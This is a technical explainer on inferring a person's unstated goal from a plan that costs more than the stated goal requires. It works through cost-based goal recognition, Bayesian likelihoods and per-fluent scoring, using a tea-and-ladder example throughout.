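# Inferring an Unstated Goal from a Plan That Costs More Than It Should

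## The task and its terms

Goal recognition is the problem of using someone's actions to work out what they want. Researchers in automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions, usually assume an observer who sees some actions and chooses from a list of possible goals. In a narrower case, the person states a goal and supplies a plan that costs more than that goal requires. The extra cost may be evidence that the person also wants something else.

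Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, are poor, and a robot that looks for the easiest way to make tea will use them. The user hopes for good leaves and gives the robot a plan: fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. Someone who only wanted tea would not need the ladder. The user does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. Since the robot cannot follow the plan, it has to work out what the plan was for.

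People have ordinary reasons for not stating everything they want. The tea drinker may have forgotten to mention the leaves, or may never have thought that tea could come from bad ones. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on things people want but don't mention because they seem unavoidable. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. Every route the tourist knows crosses the river and passes through the centre, so there seems to be no need to ask for either. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026), a bank customer tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit-card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

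### Planning vocabulary

The formal terms come from STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, use for goal recognition. A fluent is a statement about the world that is true or false in each state, such as "the tea is made". A state is a particular combination of true and false fluents, so n fluents allow for 2^n states. An action has three parts: preconditions, which are fluents that must be true before anyone can perform it, an add list of fluents that it makes true, and a delete list of fluents that it makes false. Performing action a in state s leads to the state

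(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

that is, take away what the action deletes and put in what it adds. If a precondition is false in s, the result is undefined.

A goal is a set of fluents. A plan for it is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where all of those fluents are true, whatever else is true there. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, which is the number of actions when each costs 1. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. (This is the wording of the earlier version, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*. The 2024 printing has "less than or equal", under which neither of two plans tied for the lowest cost would be optimal.) The optimal cost of a goal G, written c(G), is the lowest cost of any plan for G.

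The paper tells the tea story but does not list the actions or their costs. The list below, constructed from that story, has seven fluents, all false at the start, and seven actions that cost 1 each.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch ladder | none | ladder in hand | none |
| Place ladder | ladder in hand | ladder at cupboard | ladder in hand |
| Climb | ladder at cupboard | ladder climbed | none |
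| Take good leaves | ladder climbed | leaves in hand, good leaves used | none |
| Take poor leaves | none | leaves in hand | none |
| Boil water | none | water boiled | none |
| Brew | leaves in hand, water boiled | tea made | leaves in hand |

Two of the fluents, "ladder climbed" and "good leaves used", record what happened during the plan, and once true they stay true. Planning models commonly use fluents like these to express a condition on the course of a plan as a condition on its final state. A more careful list of actions would have separate brewing actions for good and poor leaves, which would not change the costs, and would require climbing back down, which would add a step to the ladder plan.

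The observed plan is to fetch the ladder, place it, climb, take the good leaves, boil water and brew, which costs 6. The cheapest plan for "tea made" is to take the poor leaves, boil water and brew, which costs 3. No shorter plan works, because brewing needs both leaves and boiled water and no single action supplies both, so c(tea made) = 3.

The cost gap is the cost of the observed plan minus the optimal cost of the goal under consideration, here 6 − 3 = 3. The three extra units come from fetching, placing and climbing the ladder. Taking the good leaves doesn't add to the gap, because the short plan also needs some form of that action.

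### Stated goal, hidden goal, and whose model

The principal, or "the person" for short, is whoever wants the goal and supplies the plan. The observer is the system that sees the plan and infers the goal. Papers on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its user really wants) call the observer "the robot", though it doesn't need a body. The stated goal, G^H, is the set of fluents the person asked for, here {tea made}. The hidden goal, G*, is the full set the person wants, here {tea made, good leaves used}. The hidden goal includes the stated one, so only part of it is hidden.

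The plan limits what G* can be. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the plan would achieve everything the person wants if it worked as the person expects, so every fluent of G* must be true in the final state the person expects. In the tea example, five fluents are true at the end: ladder at cupboard, ladder climbed, good leaves used, water boiled and tea made. The person stated only the last and may or may not want each of the other four, which leaves 2^4 = 16 possible hidden goals. The paper can also handle a wish to avoid something by adding a fluent for its negation, which increases the count.

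They call a stated goal G^H misaligned with G* if the robot has at least one sequence of actions that achieves G^H but not G*. It is enough that the robot could make tea from the poor leaves, whether or not it ever would. Sikes and Sreedharan use the same definition in their study of language models.

Everything above depends on which actions are available, and the person and the observer can disagree about that. The person's model consists of the actions, effects and starting state that the person believes apply when making the plan. The observer's model consists of those that actually apply to the system that must act. In the tea task, the person's model includes "climb" but the robot's does not, so the plan fails at its third step in the robot's model. To use the good leaves, the robot needs an action that is not in the table, such as reaching up with a long arm.

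The optimal costs have to come from the person's model, since that is where the person compared plans (if they compared plans at all). In the example, the gap is 3 only if the person knows about the poor leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave open whether the person forgot to mention the quality of the leaves or overlooked the poor ones altogether. If they overlooked the poor leaves, "take poor leaves" is missing from their model, the ladder plan is the lowest-cost way to make any tea, c(tea made) is 6 and the gap is zero, although the person wants the same thing. The figures of 6, 3 and 3 assume that the person knew about the poor leaves and forgot to mention quality. They also assume that the observer has the person's model to compute with and that both models use the same fluents, as Mechergui and Sreedharan do.

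### From costs to probabilities

A cost gap is a number of units of cost, and an observer who wants a degree of belief has to convert it. The conversion uses Bayes' rule. The prior P(G) is the probability that the person has goal G before the observer sees any plan. The likelihood P(π | G) is the probability that someone with goal G would produce the plan π. The posterior P(G | π) is the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the plan:

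P(G | π) = α × P(π | G) × P(G),

where α is whatever number makes the posteriors of all the goals add up to 1.

The likelihood is the difficult term because it requires an assumption about how people choose plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, assume a Boltzmann distribution. The probability of a plan for G is proportional to exp(−β × cost), and a sequence of actions that fails to achieve G has probability zero. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the positive constant β the rationality parameter. A person hardly cares about cost when β is close to zero, and almost always picks one of the cheapest plans when β is very large.

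Suppose that only two plans are in play, the ladder plan at cost 6 and the short plan at cost 3, and let β = 1. (Plans that differ only in when the water boils count as one.) For someone who just wants tea, both plans work, and the probability of the ladder plan is

e^−6 / (e^−3 + e^−6) ≈ 0.047,

or about one time in twenty-one. For someone who wants tea from good leaves, only the ladder plan works, so its probability is 1. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, the posterior for good leaves is 1 / (1 + 0.047), about 0.95.

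The ladder plan costs 6 under both hypotheses, so its cost alone does not distinguish them. A person who only wants tea passed up a much lower-cost plan, whereas a person who wants good leaves had no better option. The comparison therefore needs the optimal cost under each hypothesis as well as the cost of the observed plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan apply the same idea to one fluent at a time.

The answer also depends on the prior and on β, neither of which the plan supplies. If the prior for good leaves is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the posterior falls from 0.95 to 0.70. With the prior still at 0.1, the posterior is 0.38 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 2. Ramírez and Geffner call it "very reasonable" to assume that people favour cheaper plans, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) to support a noisily rational model of the decision-maker, but neither point determines β for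 a particular person making tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan set it to 1 in their experiments.

### From stored plans to a model of actions

Early work on plan recognition did not compute optimal costs. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner listed the theory that Henry Kautz and James Allen published in 1986 among approaches that mostly relied on handcrafted plan libraries or on algorithms with no connection to planning. A plan library stores known ways to reach each goal, and a recogniser that uses one looks for a goal with a stored plan that fits the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner replaced the library with a model of the available actions, from which a planning algorithm generates the optimal plans for each goal. This change is important for hidden goals, which are conjunctions, such as tea and also good leaves. Ramírez and Geffner point out that without a model of the actions, it is not clear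 in general when plans for two separate goals combine into a plan for both. Little is lost by replacing libraries, since Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, written in 2009, show how to translate them into STRIPS. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) still lists libraries as one of the two prevalent approaches. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) borrows its probabilistic view of how plans unfold from library methods, but notes that such methods typically have to enumerate their plans and lack full preconditions and effects.

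In a book chapter on plan recognition, Kautz separates "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people arrange their actions to make their intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer cannot assume this. The tea case falls somewhere between the two. The tea drinker is deliberately explaining how to make tea, but did not design the plan to reveal a wish for good leaves, and may not realise that the wish needs revealing.

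### Inputs and output

In the 2009 formulation a recognition problem has three inputs: a planning domain (fluents, starting state and actions), a set of possible goals, and a sequence of observed actions, which may be only some of the actions the person performed. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) still adopts this formulation. The probabilistic version of 2010 adds a prior over the goals. For a hidden goal behind a stated one, the observer needs:

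- the person's model, with a cost for each action;
- the stated goal G^H;
- the observed plan, complete and in order;
- the candidate fluents, which are those true at the end of the plan in the person's model and not already in G^H;
- a value for β and a prior over the candidates, even if the prior only treats them all alike.

The output is a probability or a ranking score for each candidate. It need not single out one hidden goal. In the tea example, the observer would learn how well each of the four unstated fluents, including "ladder climbed", explains the effort spent on the ladder.

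The list omits the observer's own model because inferring what the person wants does not require it. A robot that cannot climb can still recognise that a ladder was the way to reach better leaves. The observer needs its own model afterwards, to find out whether it can achieve the inferred goal another way.

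## Ramírez and Geffner: recognising a goal with a planner

A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and returns a plan. Ramírez and Geffner used planners to recognise goals by turning a question about somebody's behaviour into ordinary planning problems. In 2009 they used a yes-or-no test for each candidate goal, and in 2010 they replaced the test with a probability. Both versions compare two optimal costs for each goal, and the method for finding hidden goals grew out of that comparison.

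### A test for perfectly efficient people

The 2009 version assumes that a person wastes no effort and so follows an optimal plan for their goal. Ramírez and Geffner therefore keep a candidate goal only if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the same order. Other actions may come in between, since the observer may have missed some. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a contains the sequence b, d, a, but not b, d, c, because no c follows the d.

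Their first illustration is a map of eleven rooms. An agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and, later, from F to G. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one shortest route to K, but no shortest route to C does. The test therefore rules out C but cannot rank I against K.

In the tea task, no optimal plan for "tea made" involves a ladder, so seeing the person fetch one rules out plain tea as the goal. Tea from good leaves remains a possible goal, because the ladder plan is optimal for it.

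The same test works if the observer sees only that some fluent has become true, because a dummy action with that fluent as both precondition and effect can stand in for the observation. It also works if there are actions the observer could not have missed. The observer can then delete from the model any of those actions it didn't see.

### Turning observations into goals

Checking the definition directly could mean going through every optimal plan for a goal, and there may be thousands. Ramírez and Geffner avoid this by changing the planning problem so that an ordinary goal expresses "the plan contains the observations". For each observed action a, they make these additions:

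- a new fluent, here called matched(a), which is false at the start;
- a copy of a with the same preconditions, effects and cost, which also makes matched(a) true;
- if another observed action b comes immediately before a, the precondition matched(b) on the copy.

If the same action occurs twice among the observations, the second occurrence gets a new name. No action deletes a "matched" fluent, and only the copy of a can add matched(a). A plan therefore makes all of these fluents true only if it performs the observed actions in the observed order. The original actions stay in the model so that plans can also use them at other points.

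Let X be the set of all the new fluents. The test then becomes:

G survives if and only if c(G ∪ X) = c(G).

Any plan that achieves G and X together also achieves G, so c(G ∪ X) cannot be lower than c(G). If the two are equal, the cheapest plan for the larger goal is also an optimal plan for G, and it contains the observations. If c(G ∪ X) is higher, no plan for G that contains the observations is optimal. The copies leave c(G) unchanged, since a plan can always use the original action at the same cost. In effect, the observations become extra goals, and G remains a candidate if achieving them adds no cost.

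The planner therefore computes two numbers for each candidate goal. The second takes less work than a full planning problem, because the search only has to check whether a plan of cost c(G) exists for the larger goal and can abandon any plan that exceeds that cost.

### YEAR, YEAST or TRAY

Ramírez and Geffner give an example in Blocks World, a standard toy domain in which a hand moves one block at a time. Six lettered blocks stand in a single tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The person wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the hand lift T off A, lift R off E, and pick T up from the table.

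The first two actions are useful for all three words, since everything above E has to move. The third action helps distinguish the words. T is not in "year", so there is no reason to touch it again once it is out of the way. In "yeast" it is the bottom letter and can stay on the table. In "tray" it is the top letter, so it has to wait somewhere until A and R are in place. An optimal plan that leaves T on the table in the meantime contains all three observations.

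Ramírez and Geffner give an optimal cost of 14 for each of the three words. Adding the observations as goals leaves the cost of TRAY at 14 and raises the other two above 14, so only TRAY remains a candidate. A count by hand, at two actions for every block moved, gives 14 for YEAR and YEAST but 16 for TRAY, which takes eight moves instead of seven. The result is the same with either count, because the test depends only on whether the observations raise a word's cost, and they don't raise TRAY's.

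### How far the test narrows the list

The 2009 experiments cover four domains. In block words, the recogniser infers which word somebody is building, from lists of 20 words that share eight letters. In grid navigation, it infers where an agent is going. IPC-Grid+, adapted from a planning competition, adds keys that the agent needs to reach its destination. The keys lie in only a few places, so the same early moves can serve many goals. In logistics, the recogniser infers where packages are going. For each problem, Ramírez and Geffner chose a hidden goal, computed an optimal plan for it and gave the recogniser a random sample of the plan's actions. Each hidden goal supplied 13 observation sequences, one with the whole plan and three at each of four smaller shares of its actions.

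The table gives the average number of goals that survive the exact test, with the average run time in brackets. The original gives no unit for the times, but they are close to the times in seconds that the 2010 paper gives for similar problems.

| Domain (problems) | Candidate goals | 10% observed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words (778) | 20.3 | 10.3 (1,192) | 3.71 (1,247) | 2.08 (1,288) | 1.38 (1,353) | 1.24 (1,416) |
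| Grid navigation (718) | 11.3 | 2.03 (2,352) | 1.25 (2,120) | 1.14 (2,053) | 1.04 (2,076) | 1.03 (1,915) |
| IPC-Grid+ (303) | 6.5 | 2.01 (125) | 1.23 (131) | 1.21 (136) | 1.15 (142) | 1.12 (149) |
| Logistics (648) | 10.0 | 2.45 (1,433) | 1.27 (1,854) | 1.07 (997) | 1.02 (365) | 1.0 (1,179) |

In block-words, a tenth of a plan is about one action, and observing it halves the list of possible goals. In grid navigation, observing two moves cuts the possible destinations from eleven to two. Even a complete plan doesn't always identify a single goal, because an optimal plan for one goal can also be the start of an optimal plan for another.

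The exact test is slow, and most of these averages would be twenty minutes or more. Ramírez and Geffner also tried two approximations, one with a planner that doesn't guarantee optimal plans and one with no search at all. Neither averaged more than 25 seconds in any row of the table. In grid navigation, both selected the same goals as the exact test once the recogniser had 30% of the actions, but in block words agreement fell as low as 59%.

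These figures measure how much the test narrows a list of possible goals. They can't show whether it finds the right one, because the observations always came from an optimal plan for the hidden goal, so that goal passes the exact test by definition. This isn't guaranteed when the observations come from people who sometimes waste a step.

### One wasted step

Suppose the tea drinker's plan has the robot boil the water twice, which raises the plan's cost to 7. The second boiling achieves nothing, so no optimal plan contains it, whether the goal is plain tea, tea from good leaves or any other combination of fluents true at the end. The test eliminates all these goals and leaves the observer with no explanation, although the ladder is as informative as before.

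Ramírez and Geffner already had the beginnings of a remedy in 2009. The discussion at the end of their paper notes that the test only filters goals, and proposes to weight each one by

Δ(G) = c(G ∪ X) − c(G),

which is how far the person has to depart from the best plans for G in order to fit the observations. A greater distance makes the goal less probable, and the test of 2009 is the special case that keeps only the goals with a weight of zero. With the water boiled twice, the weight is 7 − 3 = 4 for plain tea and 7 − 6 = 1 for tea from good leaves. Good leaves are ahead again, and the wasted step counts equally against both.

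For a complete observed plan that achieves G, this weight equals the cost gap. Any plan that contains every observed action costs at least as much as those actions together, and the observed plan costs exactly that much. The first term is therefore the cost of the observed plan, and subtracting c(G) leaves the gap.

### The 2010 score

The probabilistic version changes the second term. Write c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observations O, and c(G, ¬O) for the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. (The sign ¬ stands for "not".) A plan counts as not complying even if it matches all the observations except the last. Ramírez and Geffner define

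Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).

They also simplify the compilation by removing the copies of actions and giving each observed action one extra effect. The first observed action makes its own "matched" fluent true, and each later one does so only if the previous observation's fluent is already true. The last fluent is true at the end of the plan exactly if the plan contains the whole observed sequence. Adding that fluent to G gives a planning problem with optimal cost c(G, O), and adding its negation gives one with optimal cost c(G, ¬O). An unmodified planner can solve both problems, and the recogniser has to run it twice for every candidate goal.

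The Boltzmann assumption again turns costs into probabilities. For the cheapest plan of each kind, it gives

P(O | G) = K exp(−β c(G, O)) and P(¬O | G) = K exp(−β c(G, ¬O)).

The person either complies with O or doesn't, so the two must add up to 1, and this determines K. Substituting it and dividing numerator and denominator by exp(−β c(G, O)) gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

The likelihood is 1/2 when complying with the observations costs the same as avoiding them. It falls towards 0 as complying costs more and rises towards 1 as avoiding them costs more. (In their 2011 paper, Ramírez and Geffner subtract in the opposite order, so a larger difference there favours the goal.) Geffner (2011), in *Planning and Plan Recognition*, explains that the observed actions are least likely under a goal if someone with that goal would have to go out of their way to perform them, and most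 likely if that person would have to go out of their way to avoid them. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior, as before, and the observer still has to choose β.

### The Noisy Walk

The main example in the 2010 paper is a walk across an 11 by 11 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and may be going to any of six cells, A to F. A horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2, about 1.41. The agent eventually reaches E, but not by a shortest path. No optimal plan for any of the six goals contains its complete path, so the 2009 test would eliminate all six.

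For the position after six steps, Ramírez and Geffner give the costs for goal A. The cheapest way to reach A that includes the steps already taken costs 7 + 3√2, about 11.24. The cheapest way that doesn't include them costs 1 + 5√2, about 8.07. For A, then,

Δ = (7 + 3√2) − (1 + 5√2) = 6 − 2√2 ≈ 3.17.

For C the difference is 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83. With β = 1 for illustration, the likelihoods are

- for A: 1 / (1 + e^3.17) ≈ 0.04;
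- for C: 1 / (1 + e^0.83) ≈ 0.30.

If the two goals had equal priors, C is now about seven and a half times as probable as A. The other four goals don't affect this ratio, since they only change the constant that makes the posteriors add up to 1. Both likelihoods are below one half because the path so far is a detour for either goal, though a much smaller one for C.

A, B and C are the most probable goals up to step 3. C and D lead after step 7, and E leads alone only after step 11. The true destination, E, is not the leading candidate for most of the walk because the score uses only the steps as evidence, and the early steps resemble the start of a trip somewhere else.

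### When the two differences disagree

The 2010 score subtracts c(G, ¬O) where the 2009 weight subtracts c(G). Ramírez and Geffner justify the change with a walker who can only move horizontally or vertically and whose first move is up. Goal M is straight above the starting point, and goals L and R are above it but off to the sides. A shortest path to any of the three can start with a move up, so the 2009 weight is zero for all of them. But the only shortest path to M starts that way, whereas a shortest path to L or R can also start sideways. The move up is therefore more likely if the goal is M, and the 2010 score ranks M first.

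Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), give numbers for a version of this case. M is ten steps away, and avoiding the observed path takes twelve, so Δ is −2. L and R are fifteen steps away with or without the observed path, so Δ is 0. With β = 1, the likelihoods would be 0.88 for M and 0.50 each for L and R.

Masters and Sardina then prove that the two differences disagree only in cases like this one, where every optimal plan for the goal contains the observations. If at least one optimal plan for G does not contain them, it is a lowest-cost non-complying plan, so c(G, ¬O) equals c(G) and the two differences are the same. They state the result for paths on a map, but the argument doesn't depend on maps. When a plan costs more than its stated goal requires, no optimal plan for that goal can contain it, so the argument applies and the 2010 difference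 for the stated goal is the cost gap.

The exception matters more for the goals that might explain the extra cost. It never arose in the path-planning problems that Masters and Sardina generated at random, and they treat it as a corner case. In the tea task, it arises when the observer considers only the three ladder steps. Every plan for tea from good leaves includes fetching, placing and climbing the ladder in that order, so no non-complying plan exists, c(G, ¬O) is infinite, and the likelihood is 1. Plain tea has Δ = 3, so its likelihood is the same as in the earlier comparison of two plans. With equal priors, the posterior for good leaves is again 0.95.

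If the observer uses all six actions of the plan instead, the posterior for good leaves falls from 0.95 to 0.91. A plan that boils the water before fetching the ladder then counts as not complying, because its order differs from the observed one. That plan also has a cost of 6, so Δ for good leaves is 0 and the likelihood drops to one half. When the water boils has nothing to do with which leaves the person wants, so an observer that uses this score has to decide which features of the plan, including the order of its steps, count as observations.

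An infinite cost can also make a program fail. In a maze with only one route to the goal, Masters and Sardina's implementation of the 2010 score returned no distribution. They count this against the 2010 formula, but the problem seems to come more from how the formula is written. They compute the likelihood as exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), which becomes infinity divided by infinity, while the equivalent form 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)) gives 1.

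### Only the best plan on each side counts

The exact likelihood of the observations is the sum of the probabilities that a person with goal G would choose each plan for G that contains O. The 2010 formula keeps only the largest term, which belongs to the lowest-cost such plan, and does the same for the plans that don't contain O. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and illustrate its effect. Suppose that G has four plans of equal cost and only one contains O. The four plans are equally likely, so the likelihood should be 1/4. The formula compares one plan that contains O with one that doesn't, which gives Δ = 0 and a likelihood of 1/2.

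Ramírez and Geffner consider the approximation reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones, and when the best plans that fit the observations and the best plans that don't are unique or have different costs. The six-action version of the tea task fails the second condition. The water can boil at any of five points before brewing, so the observed plan is one of five that cost 6. If higher-cost plans are excluded, counting these five gives a likelihood of 1/5, whereas the formula gives 1/2. Masters and Sardina give a more extreme example, a grid with two shortest paths to one goal and 3,003 to the other. The observed position lies on a shortest path to each, and the formula rates the two goals as equally probable. They point out that the 2010 score stops tracking the number of alternatives open to the person as soon as there is a second optimal path, which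 undermines any justification of the score based on that number.

*Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (2016) avoids the approximation by using a planner to generate a sample of good or varied plans. The probability of a goal is then the sum of the probabilities of the sampled plans that achieve it. The method is mainly meant to handle unreliable observations. A single false observation can leave a goal with no plan that complies with the observations, and the 2010 score then gives that goal a probability of zero, so the 2016 method lets a plan skip an observation for a penalty. Unreliable observations are less of a concern when a person hands over the whole plan than when a sensor reports fragments of it.

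Ramírez and Geffner themselves turned to sampling a year later in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), which extends their approach to partially observed settings, where actions have uncertain effects and the person doesn't know the full state of the world. A planner supplies the expected cost of reaching each goal, and the recogniser uses these costs to simulate many attempts at each goal. The likelihood of the observed actions given a goal is the fraction of attempts at that goal that contain them. In one example, a man opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. He may want item A, which is probably in drawer 1, or item B, which is probably in drawer 2, or both. With priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both, the posteriors are 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The method still assumes that the person and the observer share one model of the world, and Ramírez and Geffner leave mismatched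 models for future work.

### The 2010 experiments

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 score on six domains. Block Words, Easy IPC Grid and Logistics are variants of the earlier benchmarks. Ramírez and Geffner built the other three from plan libraries that other researchers had published. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker attacks a set of servers; in Campus, a student's movements reveal an activity; and in Kitchen, somebody is making breakfast, lunch or dinner. All candidate goals had equal priors, every action cost 1, and each combination of domain and share of observed actions had 15 problems.

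They computed the costs in three ways. The first used HSP*f, an optimal planner, with up to four hours per recognition problem. The second used LAMA, which doesn't guarantee optimal plans, and took the best plans it found within 240 seconds. The third stopped LAMA at the first plan it found. In the table, each pair of numbers is the fraction of problems in which the hidden goal was among the most probable, first with 10% and then with 50% of the actions observed.

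| Domain | Candidate goals | Hidden plans | Optimal planner | LAMA, 240 s | LAMA, first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Words | 20 | optimal | 1 / 1 | 0.75 / 1 | 0 / 0.54 |
| Easy IPC Grid | 7.5 | optimal | 0.75 / 1 | 0.75 / 1 | 0.75 / 1 |
| Intrusion Detection | 15 | optimal | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Logistics | 10 | optimal | 0.9 / 1 | 0.9 / 1 | 0.6 / 1 |
| Campus | 2 | suboptimal | 0.93 / 1 | 0.93 / 1 | 0.67 / 0.8 |
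| Kitchen | 3 | suboptimal | 0.88 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 |

With costs from the optimal planner, observing half of the actions was enough to put the hidden goal among the leaders in every problem. The 240-second setting did as well as the optimal planner when at least 30% of the actions were observed. In Block Words with every action observed, it took about 240 seconds, while the optimal planner took 2,100. Stopping at the first plan was much faster but risky, because the score is a difference between two costs and an error in either can reverse the order of the goals. In Block Words, this setting put the hidden goal among the leaders in only 73% of problems, even with every action observed.

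Some of the failures at 10% come from the score itself. Ramírez and Geffner point out that the hidden goal can score lower than another goal even when the person follows an optimal plan for the hidden one. This can happen when the person had other optimal plans for the hidden goal but would have had no such choice for the other goal, so the other goal predicts the observations better. Ramírez and Geffner consider this entirely reasonable.

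The experiment tests how the method ranks goals, not how accurate its probabilities are. With equal priors, the goals with the smallest Δ are the most probable whatever the value of β, so the figures would be the same even if the probabilities were far too extreme or far too close to equal.

It also provides little evidence about wasteful plans, which were the reason for the new score. In the first four domains the observations came from optimal plans, as in 2009. Only Campus and Kitchen used suboptimal plans, and they had two and three candidate goals respectively. In Campus, with the optimal planner, the hidden goal alone ranked first when 30% or more of the actions were observed. The Kitchen result is less clear. With all the observable actions available, the hidden goal always ranked first or tied for first, but an average of 1.47 of the three goals held that rank, and a random selection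 of that size would include the hidden goal about half the time.

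## Scoring one extra fluent by the cost it explains

Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser starts from a list of complete goals and compares them. An observer who has a stated goal and a plan for it already knows part of the goal and wants to know what to add. In the tea task, comparing every possible hidden goal would mean comparing 16 sets of fluents. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider the unstated fluents one at a time instead. For each one, they compute what the cheapest plan would have cost if the person had wanted that fluent as well as the stated goal. The closer this cost comes to the cost of the observed plan, the higher the fluent scores:

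p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |C(π) − c(G^H ∪ {f})|).

Here f is the fluent, C(π) is the cost of the observed plan, and c(G^H ∪ {f}) is the optimal cost of achieving the stated goal with f added. ∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bars make a negative difference positive.

In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner also compared a goal with the same goal plus extra fluents, but their extra fluents stood for observed actions. Here the extra fluent is something the person may want.

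### From a plan to a list of scores

The observer computes the scores in five steps:

1. Simulate the observed plan in the person's model, from the starting state that the person believes in.
2. List the fluents that are true at the end.
3. Remove the fluents that the person stated.
4. For each remaining fluent f, use a planner to find the optimal cost of G^H ∪ {f} in the person's model.
5. Subtract that cost from the cost of the observed plan and put the difference into the formula.

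In the tea task, the first three steps leave the four unstated fluents found earlier. The table gives their scores for β = 1, and the last row gives the score for the stated goal alone.

| Added to "tea made" | A cheapest plan | Optimal cost | Cost left over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves used | fetch ladder, place it, climb, take good leaves, boil, brew | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder climbed | fetch ladder, place it, climb, take either leaves, boil, brew | 6 | 0 | 1 |
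| Ladder at cupboard | fetch ladder, place it, take poor leaves, boil, brew | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Water boiled | take poor leaves, boil, brew | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | take poor leaves, boil, brew | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |

The cost gap for plain tea is 3. Adding "good leaves used" closes it, because no plan for tea with good leaves has a lower cost than the observed one. Adding "ladder at cupboard" accounts for fetching and placing the ladder but not for climbing it, so a gap of 1 remains. Adding "water boiled" leaves the gap at 3, because every plan for tea already boils water.

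The explained cost of a fluent is the amount by which it shrinks the gap:

E(f) = c(G^H ∪ {f}) − c(G^H).

The explained cost is 3 for good leaves and for climbing the ladder, 2 for the ladder at the cupboard, and 0 for boiled water. The cost left over is the gap minus the explained cost, so ranking fluents by score gives the same order as ranking them by explained cost.

A low score is not evidence that the person doesn't want the fluent. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody would think to ask for tea made with water, because they couldn't imagine making it any other way. The tea drinker surely wants water in the tea, yet boiled water has the lowest score in the table because wanting it doesn't explain the ladder.

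The cost of the observed plan is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the order of the candidates. If the plan boils the water twice, its cost rises to 7 and one more unit is left over in each row. This multiplies every score by about 0.37, giving 0.37, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02, so the ratio between the scores for the good leaves and the water stays the same.

Costs from the robot's model would give misleading scores. That model has no action for climbing, so it contains no plan for making tea from good leaves. The cost of that tea would be infinite, and good leaves would score 0. If the robot had a long arm and could take the good leaves in one step, the tea would cost 3 in the robot's model, and good leaves would score 0.05, the same as boiled water. Mechergui and Sreedharan add that the person may instead supply a plan that the person could carry out. The calculation is the same, but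 it uses the person's model of their own abilities.

### Why the ladder ties with the leaves

Mechergui and Sreedharan report the same tie in their version of the tea task, where using the ladder and using the good leaves share the highest probability. Most people would say that the person wants the leaves and uses the ladder to get them, but the costs don't distinguish the goal from the means.

In the person's model, every plan that uses the good leaves includes climbing the ladder, and "ladder climbed" stays true afterwards. Any plan for tea from good leaves is therefore also a plan for tea with the ladder climbed, so the second goal can't cost more than the first. For the same reason, any necessary means that leaves a lasting fluent can tie with the end it serves but can't outscore it.

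Whether they tie depends on what the end costs once the means is in place. Taking the good leaves costs 1, but it replaces taking the poor leaves, which also costs 1, so the end adds no cost for someone already at the top of the ladder.

Suppose instead that the person uses the ladder to get biscuits from the top shelf and makes the tea with the poor leaves. This plan costs 7, because taking the biscuits is a step that plain tea doesn't need. The optimal cost of tea with biscuits is also 7, so biscuits score 1. Tea with the ladder climbed still costs 6, so the ladder scores 0.37. The biscuits score higher than the ladder because getting them takes an extra step after the climb.

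Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot address this kind of uncertainty by asking the person about individual fluents. The scores help the robot choose which question to ask, so it doesn't have to treat the ladder as part of the goal when fluents tie for the highest score.

### Upper and lower limits

For every fluent f that the plan makes true,

c(G^H) ≤ c(G^H ∪ {f}) ≤ C(π).

As in the 2009 test, the first inequality holds because any plan for the larger goal is also a plan for the smaller one. The second holds because the observed plan achieves both the stated goal and f in the person's model, and the cheapest plan that does this can't cost more than the observed one.

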